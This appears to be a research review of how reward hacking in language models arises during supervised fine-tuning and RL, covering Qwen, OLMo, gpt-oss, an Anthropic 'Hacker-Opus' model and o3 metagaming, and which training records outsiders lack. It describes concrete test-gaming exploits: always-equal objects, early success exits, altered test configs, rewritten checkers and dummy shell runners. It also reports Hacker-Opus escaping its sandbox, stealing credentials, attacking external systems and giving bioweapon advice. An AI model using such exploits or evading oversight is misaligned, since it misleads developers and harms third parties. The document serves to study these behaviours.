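The clearest evidence that hacks in the SFT data cause hacking during RL comes from a control run on Qwen2.5-7B. Khalifa and colleagues removed those hacks and repeated the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. The two SFT datasets were otherwise the same, so fewer than 200 examples determined whether the model hacked almost always or almost never.

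Llama 3.1 8B resisted even though it is about the same size as the two most susceptible models. Its undisclosed earlier training may explain this, or the model may have needed more examples.

### How many examples does it take?

To see whether the proportion of hacks matters, Khalifa and colleagues made SFT datasets of 2,000 examples each, with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. They replaced honest examples with hacks, so the size of the dataset and the amount of training stayed the same. In all three small models they tested, hacking started latest with 5% hacks.

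The proportion of hacks in the training data had less effect on the final hacking rate. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with any of the three datasets. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached between 45% and 52% with the two datasets that had more hacks.

Compared with the earlier runs, these suggest that the proportion of hacks matters more than their number. The original dataset contained almost as many hacks as the 10% version, but spread among nearly eight times as many examples. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on the original and rose to about 80% after training on the smaller set. The original also gave the model far more practice without hacks, which could have reduced its need to hack.

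Honest examples may even reduce hacking in a model that would otherwise discover a hack. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after RL alone, but about 19% after SFT on data that was 95% honest. One figure comes from a final test and the other from the training curve, so confirming this would require a run with no hacks in the SFT data.

### Different training, different hacks

Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen hacks during SFT, rewrote the checking function in nearly every hack. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned through RL alone, changed the target instead. In one puzzle, both models had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 7B model left the expression blank and made the check return True. The 3B model found an expression that equals 175 and changed the target to 175.

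Khalifa and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model a particular way to cheat as well as a willingness to cheat. This is consistent with o4-mini's hacks, which included changes to the checking function. But the models also differ in size, and a smaller model might make the simpler edit regardless of its training. A better comparison would use Qwen2.5-3B in both conditions and test whether seeded SFT makes it switch from changing the target to rewriting the checking function.

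### Telling a model about hacks before RL

A researcher can also add descriptions of exploits to the text a model is trained on before post-training. Anthropic did this in a 2025 study using its own production coding environments. Claude models that learned to reward hack in those environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by helping malicious users and sabotaging safety code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to much broader misbehaviour.

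Outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's study on Claude, so in March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a reproduction using OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B and gpt-oss at 20B and 120B. Because OLMo 3 has base checkpoints, the institute could train it on new text before any post-training, as Anthropic had done.

The institute's coding environment had three flaws. A program could return an object that Python treats as equal to everything, end the run early with a code that signals success, or add a configuration file that changes how the testing tool reports results. The institute ran RL in two main designs:

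- In the prompted design, the instructions described the three hacks and told the model not to use them. The OLMo models started from SFT checkpoints.
- In the document design, the OLMo base models trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing the hacks, then on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples. The RL prompts didn't mention the hacks. The gpt-oss models started from OpenAI's finished versions, the only ones available.

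All four models learned to hack in the prompted design at most settings of the KL penalty. The document design is more informative because it separates knowledge of the hacks, which came from the documents, from their widespread use, which came from RL. After training on the documents, models mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before, but they very rarely used the hacks on coding tasks with no hints. RL then made hacking common in both runs of both OLMo models.

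This also helps explain why Hu and colleagues could raise or lower hacking with documents alone. Their documents made claims about how Claude behaves, while the institute's explained how particular hacks work. Telling a model what it tends to do may change its inclinations more than telling it how hacks work.

Two features of the experiment probably made hacking easier to learn than it would be in ordinary training. The OLMo models were trained on the invented documents without any normal text mixed in. The institute also removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on its first try, so a 7B model would have had few chances to earn reward by solving problems correctly. The institute's control runs used the same RL with the hacks disabled, so they are a good baseline for side effects of RL but can't show whether OLMo would have discovered the hacks without the documents.

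The gpt-oss models didn't learn to hack from the documents alone, but they did when the institute accidentally combined both designs and gave them the prompt as well. They were therefore able to carry out the hacks, but with only the documents they probably tried them too rarely for RL to reinforce them.

### Did hacking lead to wider misbehaviour?

The institute's models did not become consistently misaligned. It gave each one Anthropic's six tests, with a stricter judge because the original ones had marked gibberish and confused answers as misaligned. These are the results for the OLMo runs in the document design:

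| Run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

About 84% of the highest average, 12.8% in the first 7B run, comes from one of the six tests, framing a colleague. Two of the other tests must have scored zero to produce that average. The 7B control run also became slightly more misaligned, although it had no hacks to learn. In the 32B model, training on the documents alone raised the misalignment score before RL began, which Anthropic had not seen with Claude. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from training on documents about reward hacking rather than from reward hacking itself.

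The institute released its trained models, environments and documents, but not its internal training code. Another researcher used one of the checkpoints to test whether the model needed its reasoning to hack. With its reasoning deleted, the model could no longer solve the problem, but it still wrote the hack correctly in all 20 samples. That result is consistent with a true rate as low as about 86%.

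Fellows of MATS, an AI safety research programme, later replicated the work without the documents. They trained Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, and gpt-oss 120B in a wide range of flawed coding environments. Both models found hacks without being told about them, so gpt-oss can discover exploits when they are varied and easy enough to reach. In one environment, it replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success.

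Neither model became noticeably more misaligned on Anthropic's six tests, and a prompt describing reward hacking as evil made no difference. Fine-tuning the models on insecure code did produce broader misalignment, so they were capable of it. One explanation is that the invented documents taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character, whereas RL taught separate skills. But Anthropic and the institute both saw some misalignment in experiments that used prompts instead of documents. The studies also differed in models, environments and RL settings, so the cause remains unclear.

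The MATS fellows kept their environments private but offered access on request. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss 20B on some of these environments. The model's hack rate on a set of impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation, also learned to hack. Adding a reward for the principles during RL didn't reduce the hacking.

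### Starting RL from earlier checkpoints

OLMo's pretraining checkpoints also let outsiders run the same RL from different starting points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* did this with OLMo 2 7B on invented maths problems, using either correct or random rewards. It measured accuracy rather than hacking, but it shows how differently RL can affect two similar-looking checkpoints.

The effect of RL depended on how far training had progressed at each checkpoint. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Once midtraining began, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly. In one comparison, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

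Later checkpoints also produce better rollouts, which could explain why they learn more. To check, the researchers took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from just after the start of midtraining, only 5 billion tokens later. They trained both on identical saved rollouts with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of rollouts:

| Rollouts from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain |
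|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Midtraining checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Midtraining checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts, so better rollouts can't be the whole explanation. The 80% result is misleading on its own. That run gained 66.5 points, and all 16 runs together gained about 72, so the other 15 barely improved in total. Reachability, the paper's term for a checkpoint's potential, is the highest average performance that further training can achieve. The paper's most striking numbers come from the best of many runs, so they don't measure reachability.

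The prompt mattered as well. When the researchers replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one midtraining checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. With random tokens alone, it never exceeded 23%. Random rewards can't have taught the model which answers were right, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour it already had.

The same design could locate the source of a hack better than counting hacks in each checkpoint. A researcher could run the same short course of RL against a flawed grader from several points in pretraining and midtraining, then compare the average exploit rates at the end. If two checkpoints both start near zero but only the later one learns to hack, the training between them made the model more likely to learn the hack.

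A study that runs RL from released checkpoints would need several seeds per checkpoint. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) trained a 1B model with OLMo 2's architecture and started RL at different points in pretraining. When RL started from very early checkpoints, two seeds could have nearly identical reward curves but very different scores on new problems, so matching reward curves don't guarantee that two runs have learned the same thing.

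### Do models carry hacks over to new situations?

Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems with no puzzle to alter. They counted hacks only among programs that passed the visible tests. The hack rate rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after RL for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, the three models ended with rates between 10% and 14%.

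Qwen2.5-7B had learned to rewrite the check in the puzzles, but on HumanEval the models hardcoded expected outputs instead. Khalifa and colleagues take this change as a sign that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. Penalising hacks during RL on the puzzles cut Qwen2.5-7B's later hacking rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which supports a link to the puzzle training. However, the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the puzzle prompt and also stated that only passing the test would earn reward. Hardcoding is common in public code too, so in this familiar setting the models may have returned to a shortcut they already knew.

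EleutherAI found large differences between model families. It first trained Qwen3 8B and 14B with RL in several setups, and hacking grew very slowly unless the prompt asked for it. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. In a later fine-tuning experiment, gpt-oss 20B often used unfamiliar exploits without being asked, while Qwen3 32B rarely did.

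This makes gpt-oss look more likely to hack in general, but the tests all used programming problems with hints about the flaw. The tendency to hack can't be a fixed property of a model family, because Qwen3-8B became one of the models that hacked most in the puzzle experiment after exposure to a few hacks.

EleutherAI's later experiment with gpt-oss 20B is less useful on this point than it first appears. EleutherAI describes the exploits in its test as absent from training, but also says it trained the model on the test split. If it did, the high exploit rate at the end reflects training on those exploits rather than transfer from others.

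### A drive for high scores, or learned tricks?

A model that hacks often might have learned to seek a high score by whatever means work, or it might have learned a collection of tricks that it applies to tasks that seem to suit them. The difference matters for safety because patching the known flaws would stop the tricks but leave a score-seeking model looking for other flaws.

OpenAI gives a usable definition of the first kind, which it calls reward-seeking. The model forms an idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. It may value approval for its own sake or pursue it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification.

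Much of the evidence from open models is consistent with the models having learned tricks. Qwen2.5-7B used one method in almost all its hacks. The released OLMo checkpoint kept hacking without any reasoning, as a memorised routine would. The MATS fellows found that their models often tried the first exploit they came up with and gave up if it failed, even when looking around would have revealed an easy one. The models also hacked much more on software tasks than on others. Khursheed and colleagues saw a similar limit. After RL on flawed coding tasks, the models with principles still hacked less than the original model on written tasks, such as a thank-you note that earned points for words like "grateful".

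Another result from the puzzles supports the same conclusion. Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models with a prompt that described the loophole, and both exploited it nearly every time. When they removed the description, hacking almost disappeared, although the prompt still said that only a passing test would earn reward. A model with a strong drive for reward should have kept using a method that had already worked.

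None of this rules out a drive. A model that cares only about its score has no reason to vary a hack that always succeeds, so a repetitive hack fits both readings. Hacking without reasoning shows the model no longer needs to deliberate, but it may have deliberated while it was learning. Giving up early could reflect limited skill. The gpt-oss model trained by the MATS fellows also invented some new exploits, such as calculating results in advance when a task measured its speed.

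Transfer to new exploits is also ambiguous evidence. We would expect it from a model with a drive for reward, but a model that has learned many tricks will also fairly often have one that suits a new task. Stronger evidence would be a model pursuing reward in a way that resembles nothing in its training.

### Anthropic's reward seeker

Anthropic appears to have deliberately produced a reward-seeking model. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They wanted to see what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking in its normal training.

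The model, called Hacker-Opus, did much more than alter tests. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, it had notes from an earlier agent that had rejected a similar attack on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus concluded that the target looked real and attacked anyway. The checkpoint it started from never made an unauthorised attack, so the additional RL probably caused the change.

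Besides the attacks, Hacker-Opus gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and its reasoning placed strong emphasis on satisfying the grader. The attacks could still be an elaborate use of coding skills, but this other behaviour is harder to explain that way. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

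Hacker-Opus therefore seems to have a drive for high scores that operates only when a score is available. This could also explain why the MATS fellows found hacking without broad misalignment. Most tests of character have no obvious grader, so a reward seeker would pass them. But the fellows' models also did poorly in some unfamiliar environments that offered a reward, so they seem to have had a weaker drive, less skill, or both.

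Scale and training may explain the difference. Hacker-Opus is probably far more capable than the 7B and 32B OLMo models, and it trained on production environments. Outsiders can't easily vary these factors separately.

### A test that could separate them

The best test changes only the model's beliefs about what the grader will reward. A reward seeker should change its behaviour to match, while a model with learned tricks should keep using them even if they no longer earn reward.

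Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used this approach on checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. It used synthetic documents to give a model a belief about the grader, then made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
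|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would score well. A collection of tricks or a general decline in character doesn't easily explain this. The model seems to have become much more responsive to the grader during RL. Apollo also found that a version of gpt-oss 120B trained to hack was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences, presumably compared with the original. This suggests that training an open model to hack can also make it at least somewhat more reward-seeking.

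The institute's OLMo models would be good candidates for the same test. A researcher could take copies from before and after RL, then train half of each group on documents saying that the grader accepts any passing program, and the other half on documents saying that it rejects programs that use the three known hacks. If the hacking model responded to the second set of documents by giving up those hacks and looking for others, it would be acting like a reward seeker. If it kept using the same three, it would be following a habit.

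The researcher would also need to vary the stated preferences of the user and the developer, because a reward seeker should respond most to the grader's preferences, while a merely obedient model would follow any preference it reads about. Some of the choice tasks should not involve programming, so that the model can't rely on familiar code.

A positive result would not show why the model wants the grader's approval. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models probably seek it for its own sake rather than for an ulterior motive, and that the two may lie on a continuum. A model that sought approval only to avoid being modified could behave the same way in this test, because pleasing the grader would serve either aim. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would have to create a case where pleasing the grader leads to modification.

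## Which missing releases limit outside researchers?

Outside researchers need a developer's training records to learn what caused reward hacking in its model, and most of those records are private. They can work around some missing records fairly well, but others hardly at all.

### Records of the RL run

The most useful missing release is the text a model wrote during RL, together with the reward for each attempt. These records would help show whether RL produced a hack or amplified a behavior the model already had. Without them, Bharadwaj and Kirk could not trace the late rise in OLMo 3's mentions of testing.

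Researchers can sample new attempts from checkpoints saved during RL, or use SimHack's small-model rollouts once its developers release them. SimHack's rollouts should show how hacks tend to begin in an experiment, but not how one began in OLMo 3 or R1. Storage is no obstacle to releasing the original training rollouts. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the text would take up about 170 gigabytes. One checkpoint of the model takes up about four times as much, even at one byte per weight.

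Most companies also keep their production graders and environments private. Without them, an outsider who sees a finished model edit a test file can't tell whether doing so ever earned a reward in training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that frontier models' proprietary training recipes make it impossible to isolate the effect of optimising for reward. It instead studies smaller open models trained in simple game worlds, where researchers can follow learning from start to finish. This shows what RL does with a known flaw, but not how common such flaws are in production. Outsiders can't inspect the production environments behind Hacker-Opus either.

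### Missing versions of the model

For most strong reasoning models, outsiders can't test the version from just before RL, so they can't measure what RL added. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), for example, examines models that reach the right answer to a science problem by guessing and checking instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that RLVR encourages this, because guessing and checking always beats giving up when only the final answer counts. It makes no causal claim and proposes a controlled training experiment as the next step. If a checkpoint from before RL were available, researchers could run a first test of the conjecture by rerunning the benchmark on it.

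For large models, the best substitute for a pair of checkpoints from before and after RL is the comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The comparison leaves RL's contribution uncertain because V3 had also been trained with RL. Smaller families such as OLMo 3 and MiMo-7B have such pairs, but their results may not hold for stronger models.

DeepSeek hasn't released the three Dev models from R1's training, so outside researchers can't tell which step changed R1's exploit rate. They can compare V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1, but that doesn't show whether R1 learned a hack from the SFT examples or in the final round of RL.

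Because the base model for Qwen3 32B is unreleased, outside researchers can't tell whether Qwen3 32B's habits came from pretraining or later training. Qwen2.5-32B and the reasoning models derived from it are a reasonable substitute for studying training methods, but not for finding out what Qwen3 32B learned and when. This gap also matters for studying the OLMo 3 Think model, because Qwen3 32B generated the preferred responses in its DPO data.

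Repeating a training stage with different random seeds would show whether it usually has the effect seen in one run, such as the shortcuts in OLMo 3.1. Outsiders can repeat short runs on small models, as SimHack did, but those runs don't show how much a long run on a developer's full mix of tasks would vary. The extra 21 days of RL for OLMo 3.1 took about 113,000 GPU hours. At $2 per GPU hour, the rate DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of R1-Zero, each repeat would cost about $226,000.

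The last missing release is a series of checkpoints from long agentic RL, in which a model works through many steps with tools before it receives a reward. None of the OLMo, Tülu, DeepSeek or Qwen releases includes one. Outside researchers therefore can't see when a model starts to tamper with its environment, or whether small cheats come before serious ones. The nearest substitutes are the open models that MATS fellows trained in flawed coding environments and Anthropic's published results for Hacker-Opus. Both used environments chosen because hacking was possible, so neither shows what happens in a normal run whose developer is trying to prevent hacking.

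### What OpenAI and Apollo Research measured from inside

Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown what a team can learn from checkpoints of a frontier RL run. In a September 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, they noted that o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test. They then looked for the origin of these remarks in part of o3's RL training, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of responses with such remarks on alignment evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% during that run.

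The run contained no alignment environments, so the model wasn't trained directly on these tests. The remarks also stayed at zero on capability evaluations, so the model hadn't simply learned to call everything an alignment test. But a broader behaviour, which OpenAI calls metagaming, increased on both kinds of evaluation. A model is metagaming when it reasons about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

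In a task about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In another task, awareness of the evaluation rose over training when the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it was told that a low score would. This increase therefore depended on what the model stood to lose by scoring well.

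The researchers could also compare the end of this run with the o3 that OpenAI deployed. Between the two, metagaming on the log task fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Someone with only the deployed model wouldn't see the drop, so they would have no reason to investigate its cause.

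These figures describe reasoning about graders, not exploits. OpenAI says that observed successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments during this part of the run, but gives no number. If its detectors were reliable, a model can become much more attentive to graders without often exploiting them. Outside researchers could check this if OpenAI released the exploit rate at each checkpoint and the detectors' error rates.

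No frontier developer appears to have published how often its models cheated at each stage of training. The closest findings in 2026 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, concern awareness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two from Anthropic. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. The card for Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited, and that this could affect its behaviour. Neither finding gives the share of episodes in which the model cheated.

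### Do results from small models carry over to frontier systems?

Most open experiments use models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The best evidence that their results carry over is that the training methods are similar and some of the same behaviours appear. The UK AI Security Institute's OLMo models learned the same three hacks that Claude learned in Anthropic's 2025 study. Mentions of testing rose during RL in both OLMo 3 and o3, although the two teams used different prompts and judges.

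Sensitivity to graders is another similarity. The o3 experiment with broken promises also set the grader against another authority, such as the user, over coding habits like a style of writing loops. For each such feature f, Højmark and colleagues calculated

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't − rate of f when their preferences are reversed.

The gap grew over o3's RL run, while similar gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. Training gpt-oss 120B to hack widened the gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. A hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, so such training doesn't always have this effect.

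Bharadwaj and Kirk say it is unclear whether their OLMo findings apply to frontier models, because the training is quite different. Even small models of similar size can differ. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the SFT hacks that primed Qwen2.5-7B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility depends on a combination of capacity, architecture and pretraining data.

Finished frontier models differ almost as widely. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single rate from OLMo couldn't predict both, so each developer's data, graders and precautions probably matter a great deal.

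Agentic training widens the difference, because a model with tools can exploit far more than a test file. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Distilled SFT data adds another complication, because OLMo 3 probably learned to mention tests by copying DeepSeek R1, while o3's mentions of tests rose during RL. Frontier developers may also train on outputs from their earlier models, but outsiders can't see how much.

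The small models are therefore better evidence about mechanisms than about rates. A frontier developer would be wise to check its SFT data for hacks like those that primed Qwen2.5-7B, though the number of hacks needed to affect its own models might be very different.

### Why developers withhold checkpoints

One reason to withhold checkpoints is the risk of misuse. In *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in Transformer, Shakeel Hashim argues that safeguards are trivial to remove from open-weight models and that nobody can recall a dangerous model after release. He gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that still circulates widely even though its publisher withdrew it after people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Hashim was writing about a finished model, but a checkpoint from before safety training is a worse case because it has no safeguards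 to remove.

His argument is much weaker when the finished weights are already public. If anyone can strip the safeguards from R1, releasing its Dev models adds little risk. For closed models, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders query the checkpoints through an interface while the developer keeps the weights.

Developers also fear that rivals will copy them. Anthropic redacted much of an outside assessment of how fast AI is accelerating its research. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check.

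Apollo Research replies that secrets differ in how easily they leak. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much an evaluator can take out. An algorithmic idea may fit in a sentence, and then the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets of this kind.

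That reply works better for checkpoints than for graders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past dealings who says crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. An RL environment is an example, since the same file may contain both a valuable training method and the flaw that led a model to cheat.

Testing a finished model holds up its release, so developers give evaluators little time. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, eight days for one evaluator of GPT-5.5 and less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo argues that outsiders could assess earlier checkpoints while training continues, without delaying anything. Apollo has an interest in this because it plans to carry out such assessments itself,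 but its point about timing is sound.

### Access without a public release

At minimum, a developer can publish measurements without releasing weights. Apollo Research suggests that outsiders write a fixed set of tests, which the developer runs on its own checkpoints before returning the answers. This would be enough to calculate an exploit rate for every training stage, but the outsiders couldn't follow up an odd result and would have to trust that the developer ran the right checkpoints.

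Letting researchers query hosted checkpoints solves the first problem. A researcher who sees the exploit rate jump can change the prompt, count attempted exploits as well as successful ones, and test whether the model can identify the flaw. Developers already do some of this. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside testers secure access to early checkpoints for GPT-5. However, queries can't show what earned reward during training.

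Outside researchers need to see some of the training data to study where reward hacking arises. Apollo proposes choosing two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and sharing only the data used between them. This would work well for reward hacking, because a few hundred RL steps might contain both the first successful hacks and the rewards that reinforced them. A developer could also share data from an old run, whose secrets are less valuable, or run the outsiders' grading prompts on the data in-house and return the scores.

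A record of the developer's decisions would also help outside researchers interpret public checkpoints. If hacking surges during RL, the developer may fix the grader, go back to a checkpoint from before the surge and continue from there. The final series of checkpoints would then not show the surge. The developer might also add SFT data to hide the behaviour without removing its cause. Apollo wants developers to log what they saw and how they responded.

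Supervised access has a serious weakness when readers can't see the evidence. The redactions McCandlish defended were in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

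The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to redact. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers who see more confidential information may be able to publish less of their evidence, even if they reach better conclusions.

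### What came of the embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but on different terms.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

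Publication rights were also in dispute. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8. Anthropic said the claim didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic then gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, another summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, including model architecture. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. As written, these terms come close to the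 promise.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, which will assess OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. The work most relevant to reward hacking is METR's search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, for which METR can sample checkpoints and read rollouts from training. A six-person team at Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight. Its access includes records of how OpenAI intervened during training.

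In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may interview. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, given Altman's pledge. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable.

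Even so, these agreements give a few outsiders access to two of the most important missing releases, the rollouts and the checkpoints from a frontier RL run. If METR reports when hacks first appeared and what rewarded them, it will answer questions that researchers can't answer from any public release, although others still won't be able to repeat the work.

### Which releases would settle the most for their cost?

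The ranking is a judgement about which questions each release would answer, weighed against its expense and risk. The order of the middle places could easily change.

| Rank | Release | What it would settle | Cost and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RL rollouts and reward logs, starting with OLMo 3 | Whether RL discovered a hack or amplified an old one | Storage and a check for private data |
| 2 | R1's Dev models and SFT examples | Which step of R1's training changed its exploit rate, and whether the examples contained hacks | Low, since R1's weights are public |
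| 3 | Production graders and environments that a company has retired | Whether a model's exploits once earned reward | Some loss of trade secrets |
| 4 | Versions of strong reasoning models from just before RL | How much RL raised or lowered the exploit rate | Low for open models; serious misuse risk for closed ones |
| 5 | The missing Qwen3 bases | Whether habits came before or after post-training | Low, but can't separate SFT from RL |
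| 6 | Repeat seeds | Whether a stage usually has the same effect | About $226,000 for each repeat of OLMo 3.1's extra RL |
| 7 | Checkpoints from long agentic RL at frontier scale | When serious tampering starts, and what comes before it | Very high misuse and copying risk |

Rollouts come first because they are easy to share and would answer the question that checkpoints are least able to answer. They would be even more useful if released with the graders that scored them. Frontier agentic checkpoints come last only because releasing them publicly would be so risky. Letting researchers query hosted checkpoints and see some of the rollouts would provide most of the benefit, and METR's work at OpenAI will be an early test of that approach.
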